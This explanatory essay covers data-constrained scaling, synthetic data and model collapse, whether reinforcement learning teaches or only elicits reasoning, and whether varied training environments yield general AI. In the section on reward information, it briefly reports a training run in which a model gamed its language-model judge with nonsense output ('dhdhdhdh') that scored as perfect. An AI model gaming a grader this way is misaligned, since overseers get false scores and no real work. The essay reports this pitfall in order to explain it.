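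Training for too many epochs causes overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula leaves this out. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for it that grows with the number of epochs and with the ratio of weights to unique tokens. A large model therefore overfits after fewer epochs than a small one trained on the same data.

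For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, the two formulas give different optimal model sizes and numbers of epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives 950 million weights and 7 epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues' formula gives 2.2 billion weights and 3 epochs. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger model's loss was about 0.09 lower.

Web pages often duplicate each other's text, and this accidental repetition can also make models worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which repeated documents always made up a tenth of the training tokens, while the number of copies varied. A moderate-sized set of documents repeated many times did the most damage. At the worst setting, the largest model did only as well as one trained with two-thirds of the computing power and no repeated documents.

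### Text that models write

Models can also produce training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36.5 trillion a year.

This synthetic data can contain the results of new computation, even though it adds no observations of the world. For example, the axioms of arithmetic determine the factors of 2^67 − 1, but mathematicians didn't know them until 1903, when Frank Cole showed that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone given those factors can check the product by hand, without repeating the long search needed to find them from the axioms alone.

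Worked-out results can help a model in training in the same way, because it can learn them directly and build on them. This works best when something can catch the mistakes. A proof checker can reject invalid proofs, but nothing equally reliable exists for history essays. As with reinforcement learning, text that a checker has filtered no longer counts as fixed data.

Even rewording existing text helps somewhat. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that adding up to 32 machine-written versions of each web document to the training text gave a benefit that levelled off at about the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much original text. Joining the versions into one long document, or inserting explanations into the original, raised the equivalent to 1.80 times.

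Rewording probably helps because it gives a model several chances to learn a fact separately from any particular wording. A student model can also pick up knowledge from the model that does the rewording, if that model was trained on more text. Part of the gain would then come from the extra text, so rewording would help less once the best model has already been trained on all available text.

Training on model-written text also carries a risk known as model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Ilia Shumailov and others in which models were trained repeatedly on model output. As the models lost information about the original human text, their output became more uniform and less realistic.

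A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one document in 1,000 discusses a rare disease, and a model learns that proportion perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A new model trained only on those documents would never learn about it, and neither would any later one. If each new model is trained only on 1,000 documents written by the previous one, there is a 73% chance that the disease will be missing by the fifth set of documents. Sampling at a low temperature favours common outputs, which helped the chess models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but would make rare subjects disappear faster here.

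The usual remedy is to keep the original documents and add the synthetic ones, so the rare disease never drops out. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing human and synthetic text, or making the training text more diverse, reduced the problem. They describe the overall evidence on synthetic data as mixed, with the best results in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output.

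*Model Collapse Won't Happen*, an essay by Gwern (2022) that mostly concerns image generators, argues that collapse is unlikely in practice. Older data doesn't go away, and people tend to share the better outputs and complain about the bad ones. Random errors mostly increase the computing power needed. If a model keeps making the same mistake, such as drawing deformed hands, later models can learn to recognise it as that model's style and avoid it when asked for something else.

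This argument is convincing for hands, because anyone can see when they're wrong, but less so for a plausible error in a specialised field, which readers may pass on without noticing. Filtering removes only the mistakes that someone or something recognises, so synthetic text becomes harder to trust in the areas where a model is supposed to surpass the experts.

### Whether developers are scaling the right inputs

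The researcher Carl Shulman made a case for scaling in an interview that doesn't depend on any particular formula. He argued that developers are increasing the computing power used for AI about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to build a general AI, but if developers are moving quickly through the range of possible amounts, they are unusually likely to reach the required amount in any given year.

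For example, suppose the required computing power is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten factors of ten. If developers multiply their computing power by 4 each year, they cover 0.6 of a factor of ten, which gives a 6% chance of success per year. If they cover a quarter of that distance each year, 0.15 of a factor of ten, the chance is 1.5%.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replies in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that this argument is valid only if developers are scaling every input they need. He thinks one missing input is deep new ideas about intelligence. Such ideas tend to build on one another, so hiring ten times as many researchers doesn't produce them ten times as fast. Many of the new researchers are also refining existing methods.

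Text is another input that is growing more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that pre-training compute grows about 4-fold a year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3%. Shulman's argument still works if better methods can make up for the missing text. Benson-Tilsen doubts that more training of the same kind would make up for it. He thinks a language model's concepts come mostly from its data and that further training adds new ones slowly, whereas people quickly form concepts and reshape them to fit new situations.

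The disagreement is therefore about how much current methods would have to change. If developers need only a few improvements in how models use text, ordinary research will probably produce them. Finding a fundamentally different way of forming concepts could take much longer, and more computing power might not help find it.

### Getting more from each token

Recent work shows that ordinary research can still improve pre-training on a fixed stock of data. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. The usual approach of adding weights and epochs soon failed, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

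They fixed this mainly by strengthening weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues later found that strong weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%.

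Kim and colleagues did better still by training several models on the same text, from different random starting points, and averaging their predictions. Averaging may help because separately trained models pick up on different patterns in the text. Averaging three models with 300 million weights each gave a lower loss than predicted for a single infinitely large model. They estimate that averaging unlimited models of unlimited size would match the usual approach trained on 5.17 times as much text.

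The floor in the scaling formula therefore depends on the training method as well as the text. Kim and colleagues also trained one small model to imitate the averaged output of a group of eight, and kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

The benefit was larger in a specialised field. When an existing model was trained further on mathematical text, averaging several models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion. This matters for surpassing experts because the best material in most specialities is scarce.

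Xu and colleagues found a smaller gain from also training the model on copies of the text with random words hidden, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised phrases. They estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

All of these experiments were small. Kim and colleagues' main stock of text was 75,000 times smaller than Llama 3's, and their largest model had 2,000 times fewer weights than Kimi K3. They predict that the gains will continue with more text, but none of the experiments tested this at close to the scale of those larger models.

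Much larger improvements are probably possible, because people learn from far less text. Patel's sceptic says that models train on as much data as a person would encounter in 20,000 years. A 5.17-fold gain would reduce that to about 4,000 years. The believer replies that the comparison is unfair to models, because evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years.

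## What reinforcement learning adds, and where it stops

Better training methods can extract more from a fixed body of text, but they can't show whether an idea that nobody has written down would work. With reinforcement learning, the model can try the idea and receive a score. Developers rely mainly on verifiable rewards, scores that a program computes by checking the result, such as by comparing a number with an answer key or running software tests.

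### One round of training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up for mathematics. A model with 8 billion weights repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts in all. It picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 attempts differ. Each can include up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning.
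2. A program checks every final answer and scores the attempt, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software compares each score with the others for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Researchers call the result the advantage.
4. Gradient descent makes every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely in attempts with a negative one. The push is proportional to the advantage, and a cap stops one batch from changing the model too much.

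Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so it moves the weights more than twice as strongly as each success did when four were right.

Reinforcement learning can use the same problems throughout training. Khatri and colleagues' model went through one set of about 53,000 problems several times. The method still falls outside fixed data because the model's attempts and their scores are new data. Scoring with an answer key limits training to problems that someone has solved. Training with a proof checker or a test suite can also include unsolved problems, because these tools can accept a solution that no one has seen.

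### From what people can write to what a program can check

The kind of grader also affects how good a model can become. In the series of limits from Abram Demski's debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, human ratings raise the limit from what people can write to what they can recognise as good. Many readers can recognise a good novel even though few could write one. ChatGPT's developers used this method, training a second model to learn which answers people prefer and score answers accordingly. Demski expects real systems to fall short of the limit, because the rating model learns human judgement imperfectly and raters often work in a hurry.

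A program that checks results can raise the limit again. A proof checker can confirm a formal proof thousands of pages long that no mathematician could read through. But this works only where someone can write a checker, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the method as confined to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), gives two reasons why coding models have improved so dramatically. The first is that code can be checked with unit tests that pass or fail, whereas writing is much harder to judge. The second is that coding is worth more to business customers, so AI developers put more effort into it.

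Even a perfect checker can reward only the attempts a model makes. Training can't reinforce a proof that the model never finds, even if one exists. The practical limit of reinforcement learning therefore depends on how well the model explores.

### How AlphaZero got past human play

AlphaZero is the clearest case of reinforcement learning surpassing the best human play. It started with a randomly initialized neural network and the rules of the game, and played against itself. Before each move, a search program looked ahead, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The search usually chose a better move than the network would have alone, so training adjusted the network to predict both the search's choice and the eventual winner. The improved network then made later searches better.

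An earlier program, AlphaGo, learned from human games before it played against itself. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, commentators at first took one of its moves, now known as Move 37, for a mistake. In an essay on how much models learn from each attempt, Patel cites the move as a famous case of reinforcement learning teaching a completely new strategy.

Several features of board games made this possible:

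- The rules can serve as a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of games cheaply, and nothing is different in a real match.
- The rules also determine who won, so the score is always correct.
- A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves to choose from, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000.
- A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Even two random players produce a winner in Go, so useful scores arrive from the first game. A program that writes random tokens would never solve an olympiad problem.
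- Looking ahead reliably improves on the network's first choice, which gives the network something to learn from at every move.

Mathematics with a proof checker has exact rules and reliable scores, but no evenly matched opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty. Medical research lacks all three.

### Measuring whether training teaches or elicits

Language models start from pre-training instead of random weights, which gives them a supply of sensible attempts. It also raises the suspicion that reinforcement learning mostly elicits skills they already have. To test this, researchers give the base model many more attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

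pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a p = 0.01 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@1 is 1%, pass@64 is 47% and pass@256 is 92%. A model can therefore fail a problem on almost every attempt and still be likely to solve it at least once in a few hundred. Averaged over a test, pass@k at large k is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training then raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

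Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models were better with few attempts, but with tens or hundreds the original models usually overtook them. One experiment followed a 7-billion-weight model on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

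| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models could not. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model could solve 23. Its trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

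Yue and colleagues think the base model's habits both enable and restrict exploration. These habits make sensible attempts likely, but an attempt that departs from them usually turns out to be nonsense and scores zero, so training discourages departures. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning beat its own base model however many attempts each was allowed. A model of this size can therefore learn new methods, but this one learned them from the stronger model.

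Lucky guesses could distort the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would be right at least once on 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. For the base model, 5 of 6 clear cases included at least one valid solution, compared with 4 of 6 for the trained model. These results are reassuring, but they cover very few problems.

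Xumeng Wen and others make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They propose a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. A base model that often reaches right answers through bad reasoning would lose much of its advantage under this measure. They also argue that rewarding only correct answers still encourages correct reasoning.

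### When training widens the range

In later experiments, the range of solvable problems shrank in some cases and grew in others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small version of the crossover in a model with 14 billion weights. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

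Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave each up to 1,024 attempts per test question. Training again most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, training raised one model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of change on a programming test.

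Training length may matter too. Cheng and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and others, as evidence that prolonged training widens the range, with the largest gains where the base model starts out weak. Khatri and colleagues report that their own 7,400-step run was 3.5 times as long as ProRL's, which means ProRL ran for roughly 2,000 steps, compared with 450 in the table above.

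Cheng and colleagues also collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster.

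This doesn't mean that training invented the strategy. If the base model used binary search on 5% of attempts, 16 attempts would miss it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range. If the only strategy that works has a probability of 1 in 5,000, pass@1024 is 19%. If practice on other problems raises that probability to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises to almost 100%, even though the model already had the strategy.

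Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a search agent, a model with 7 billion weights, on 200 questions about documents. Some test questions required a chain of searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model had missed and missed one that the base model had solved.

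Six changes are too few to show much. If gains and losses were equally likely, they would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger. A copy of the same model that learned from expert demonstrations on the same 200 questions solved only 73. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy couldn't, and failed only one that the copy solved.

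*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search agent. After three rounds of training, the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. That is a big gain in reliability, but 16 attempts are too few to show which problems the base model could never solve. By the formula above, a problem with p = 0.01 would remain unsolved after 16 attempts 85% of the time.

A few solutions from a teacher model can change this result. A problem provides no learning signal when every attempt in the group fails, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of each model's range. They chose 20 problems near it and trained the model on a teacher model's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8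 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models could build on a first success once they had one, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding it, and at the frontier of knowledge no teacher can provide it.

### What would count as a new skill

Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of ability as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. No training could literally meet this standard, because a language model gives every token some probability and so would eventually write any solution by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

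A workable test would set the number of attempts in advance, use problems that are nearly impossible to guess, and check the reasoning. If a base model fails 1,024 times, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%. If the trained model then succeeds half the time by valid reasoning, training has raised that chance at least 170-fold. For most purposes that is a new skill, even if the base model would have succeeded on rare attempts.

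On long tasks, it is especially hard to tell whether training teaches a model a new ability or elicits one it already has. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter proofs raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model would complete the whole proof 82% of the time. It could then reliably prove theorems it almost never proved before, even though training taught it no new kind of step.

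AlphaZero also shows that training doesn't necessarily have a low ceiling just because the base model could already produce the solutions. A network with random weights will sometimes play any legal move, so every game AlphaZero later won was possible at the start, though extremely unlikely. Training made such games likely in stages, each building on what the previous stage had made common. How far language models can improve this way depends on whether training keeps bringing new solutions within reach or the loss of variety halts the process. Most of the experiments above lasted a few hundred steps on models far smaller than the leading ones, so they are weak evidence about what a long series of stages could do.

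### At most one bit per attempt

Progress of this kind is expensive because each score contains so little information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score therefore provides at most one bit, whether the attempt took a hundred tokens or a million. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

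Patel compares this with supervised learning, in which the model sees the right answer and gains −log₂ p bits:

| Chance of success | Bits from a pass-or-fail score | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

Scores therefore provide the least information on tasks where the model has the most to learn. Patel thinks this explains why reinforcement learning appears only to elicit abilities the base model already has, since training gets almost no information from a model that hardly ever succeeds and so can't improve it. Self-play avoids the problem by keeping the chance of winning near 50%. Developers of language models instead have to choose tasks of suitable difficulty.

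In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of its length. Early reasoning models wrote over 10,000 tokens per attempt, so reinforcement learning gave them less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it passes or fails, the gap is a factor of about 3 million.

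In Khatri and colleagues' loop, one round of 768 attempts yields at most 768 bits, or 96 bytes, which is only about enough to store one sentence of plain text. At that rate, 7,400 rounds would yield at most 0.7 megabytes.

A small amount of information can still change behaviour a great deal if the model already has good options. Picking the best of 1,000 familiar methods takes about 10 bits, while describing an unfamiliar method from scratch could take thousands. Reinforcement learning therefore needs much less information to select among existing abilities than to build one that has no precursor.

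The information is also noisy. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy compared the process to "sucking supervision through a straw". If a solution includes three wrong turns before the right answer, training makes every step more likely, including the wrong turns. Wrong turns should be more common in failures, so these errors partly cancel, but only over many attempts. Karpathy points out that people review their work and decide which parts went well.

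Scoring every step would provide more information, but no one has a simple way to calculate how much a partial solution is worth. Developers can use another language model as a judge, but training then tends to produce outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Karpathy recalls a run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The "solutions" began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which wasn't in the judge's training data and which the judge rated as certainly correct. Adding that example to the judge's training removes one weakness, but others remain.

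AlphaZero avoided this difficulty because its search supplied a detailed target for every move. A comment under Patel's essay estimates that these targets provide hundreds of bits per game, compared with the single bit in the final score. A comparable search for open-ended reasoning would need a reliable way to judge unfinished reasoning.

Ord himself warns against reading too much into the ratio. It concerns only the most a model could learn, and some bits are much more useful than others. It is almost always useful to know whether an agent completed its task, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He suspects that the shortage limits breadth more than depth, so that models become very strong at the tasks they practise and improve less elsewhere.

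### Returns to more computing power

Khatri and colleagues measured how far additional training helps, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on AI chips (GPU-hours). They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the average share of correct attempts after using an amount of computing power C. The researchers measured it on 1,000 problems that they had set aside from the training collection.
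- R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model that starts at 0.25, with a ceiling of 0.61 and B = 1, would score 0.43 at C_mid. Ten times as much computing power would raise its score to 0.58, and another tenfold increase would raise it only to 0.61. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000 closely.

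Each estimate of the ceiling, A, applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method, not to reinforcement learning in general. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model raised it substantially. Other choices, including the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

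A ceiling is also hard to spot early. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a formula in which every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points indefinitely. Both fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. When they extended training to 350 steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to steady growth, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning.

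The recent gains from reinforcement learning were large partly because developers had been using little compute for it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. A developer could increase that about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pre-training. After that, each tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to at least ten times the compute of the original pre-training run.

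Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing power per answer. He concludes that most future gains will have to come from longer and costlier reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ord's ratio could therefore be too high or too low, and even if it is right, falling prices could make longer reasoning affordable.

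## Whether many environments produce general ability

If Ord is right that reinforcement learning mainly improves a model's performance on the tasks it practises, developers could still build environments for every field of intellectual work and train one model on all of them. That would take an enormous number of environments, and it couldn't prepare the model for work nobody had thought to simulate. Developers would need far fewer environments if practice produced strong transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those in training.

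### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, asks which kinds of training would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). For him, an AGI must be able to handle tasks very different from those it trained on. He assumes that some setting of a model's weights would amount to an AGI, and then asks two questions about any environment:

- How much better would an AGI score there than a model with only narrow skills?
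- How easily would training reach the AGI, without getting stuck at a narrow skill that no small change to the weights improves?

Suppose an environment consists of 100 fixed mazes. A model that memorises 100 routes scores as well as one that can solve any maze, so training doesn't favour the general skill. If a program generates a new maze for every attempt, memorising stops working and the general solver scores much better. Training could still fail to produce a general solver if the mazes are so large that the model never reaches the exit at the start of training, because every attempt then scores zero and the weights don't change.

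According to the easy paths hypothesis, many environments strongly favour general intelligence and let training reach it. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones with many separate tasks. If so, developers would have to discover which special features are needed. Ngo's candidates include competition between many agents, realistic simulations and particular kinds of human feedback.

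Ngo leans towards taking hard paths seriously because games turned out not to require general intelligence. Researchers once expected that a machine would need it to play chess well, but programs that could do nothing else mastered chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft. Ngo concludes that neural networks become very good at exactly what training rewards. Each score measures performance on a particular task, so developers have no principled way to reward a model for doing well on tasks it hasn't seen. They can discourage memorising, as weight decay does, but nobody knows how much that helps to produce the kind of generality that lets people do mathematics, which evolution never selected them for.

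Variety might change what training rewards. In the 2022 AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo explains that a system can succeed in a narrow field by memorising rules of thumb, but that long tasks, scarce data or a wide range of environments require it to learn more from less data. Gwern's essay *Scaling hypothesis* is more optimistic, and proposes that hard and varied problems can force a network to learn properly instead of picking up superficial patterns, and that training on many tasks lets it learn new ones from fewer examples.

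### Why human evolution is weak evidence

One objection to hard paths is that humans became generally intelligent in an environment that nobody designed for the purpose. Ngo replies that people would observe this whether such environments were common or rare. Everyone who wonders about the origin of general intelligence lives on a planet where it evolved, and this would be true if it evolved on half of all planets with animal life or on only one in a billion. The human case is therefore proof that at least one environment works, but little evidence of how many do.

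Philosophers disagree about this kind of reasoning. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist, which would favour easy paths.

Animals that didn't become generally intelligent are also weak evidence. One reader of Ngo's post suggested elephants as an example, since they are long-lived and social, have large brains and can manipulate objects. Ngo pointed out that if elephants rather than primates had reached human-level intelligence, they would now be asking the same question about primates.

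Ngo imagines giving an animal species brains with as many neurons as a human's, without any added weight or energy use. The species' body stays the same, but its brain can evolve for a hundred million years without any contact with humans. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should develop it under these conditions. Ngo expects most would gain only narrow abilities suited to their surroundings, and would never discover scientific laws or do advanced mathematics. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from language, and many can't handle complex tools. Others might soon become so good at catching prey that more intelligence would bring no further advantage.

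This is a guess about an experiment no one can run, and Ngo admits that the selection effect weakens it too. Distantly related species share some ancient traits, such as sexual selection, that may have been necessary for human intelligence. He also lists many features of human life that could have mattered, including large groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers. If general intelligence required most of these at once, designers of training environments would have many features to reproduce.

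AI developers have one large advantage over evolution. Steven Byrnes replied to Ngo that language was hard to evolve because speakers and listeners each need the other to have the skill already. A model trained on text skips that stage. Ngo agreed and amended his post. The later discussion *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* contains a similar argument about culture. Chimpanzees evolved without a growing body of shared knowledge, so evolution didn't select them for the ability to use one. AIs train on such knowledge from the beginning.

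Ngo thinks other features will be harder to supply. Even advanced video games were far from allowing the flexible use of objects that hands make possible. A model might also need thousands or millions of example scientific theories before it learned to produce new ones.

Developers could instead try to rerun evolution on computers, and Carl Shulman has argued that with enough computing power this would eventually produce general AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, but doesn't expect it soon. He predicts that early attempts would produce almost nothing of interest, because building a world in which intelligence keeps growing takes new ideas as well as computing power. Shortcuts that reduced the computing power needed might also remove something essential. Evolution also takes many successive generations, which developers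 can't simply run in parallel.

### Whether environments were really the bottleneck

Some of Ngo's readers thought something other than a lack of environments was holding AI back, and one argued that it was computing power and algorithms. This reader said that a lack of good simulators wasn't what had kept researchers from solving Go. Researchers were also still struggling to get a single agent to master a standard set of 57 Atari games, so hundreds more games wouldn't have helped. Ngo replied that his argument was mainly about the coming decades. He asked readers to imagine that researchers suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they still wouldn't know what to train on, environments would become a bottleneck unless someone worked on them first.

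For a few years the critic was mostly right, as language models improved greatly through more computing power and more text. More recently, some models have run short of useful tasks. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already gone through more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. A further 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning tests by only 0.49 points, while training on 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. For this small model, new tasks helped much more than extra computing power. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments, which suggests that large developers have run into a similar shortage.

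Byrnes blamed the architecture. He thought the text used to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a good enough environment because the model had learned many human-like concepts from it. But he doubted that a transformer of any size could reason, because he thought reasoning required a model to build and test explanations while running. He expected a different architecture to succeed on the same text, though he wasn't very confident.

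Ngo drew the opposite conclusion from GPT-3. If a model could write so well without being able to reason, then predicting text, like playing chess, apparently didn't require reasoning. So a new architecture trained on the same text might not reason either. He still considered GPT-3 much weaker evidence for hard paths than the chess and Go programs. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, wrote that GPT-3's generality made environment design look easier, and Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had moved him in that direction.

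Developers got transformers to reason by keeping the basic architecture and adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This counts against Byrnes's prediction and supports Ngo's view that the training task matters. But these problems were mostly in mathematics and programming, where environments are among the easiest to build. Yue and colleagues also found that base models could already solve most of the same problems given enough attempts, so much of the ability probably came from text. Both facts make easy paths look more promising than Ngo's argument would suggest.

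Byrnes may still be partly right. A model that writes out its reasoning can propose, test and discard ideas while running, which is close to what he thought transformers lacked. An architecture that learned faster might also need far fewer environments. Success on problems with clear answers doesn't show that the same training would teach a model to manage a project or choose a good research question.

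### Open-ended learning in simulated worlds

Researchers tested whether variety produces general skill in game-playing agents before they tested it in language models. For years, they had usually tested an agent on the same game it trained on. OpenAI's Procgen benchmark addressed this by generating new levels for each game, so an agent could train on some levels and be tested on others.

In 2019, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers rewarded only successful hiding and seeking, so each team had to find new tricks to counter the other's. These skills transferred only partly, giving the agents an advantage on three of five other tasks in a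 similar world.

POET, a method that Rui Wang and others at Uber published the same year, generated obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It repeatedly altered the courses, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and tested walkers from one course on the others. Some courses were too hard for walkers trained only on them, but walkers that had first learned on other courses could complete them.

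DeepMind's XLand project (2021) trained agents on a much larger range of tasks, 3.4 million in all, in a simulated 3D world. On unfamiliar tasks, the agents often experimented by moving objects around until they earned a reward. AdA, a 2023 DeepMind agent, used a transformer to draw on its earlier attempts. It could work out a new task in the same kind of world within minutes, about as quickly as a person, without changing its weights.

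The XLand and AdA results show that training on varied tasks can teach an agent general methods, including how to explore. But the test tasks used the same kinds of objects, physics and controls as the training tasks. An agent trained in XLand couldn't read a contract or use a website, so its success is weak evidence about transfer between professions.

Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2024 that superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. They defined a system as open-ended for a particular observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that an observer who stops learning finds later outputs harder and harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more of the earlier outputs makes the later ones easier to predict. A television showing static isn't open-ended, because studying it never makes it easier to predict. A fixed set of mazes isn't either,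 because an observer eventually learns them all. AlphaGo qualifies, because human experts couldn't foresee some of its moves but could learn from them.

Hughes and colleagues think a language model trained once on fixed data will eventually stop producing anything new, so they want to combine such models with methods that keep generating new problems. Their definition of open-endedness helps describe what endless practice would have to provide, but meeting it doesn't guarantee broad ability, since AlphaGo met it while playing only Go.

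### Language models in unfamiliar environments

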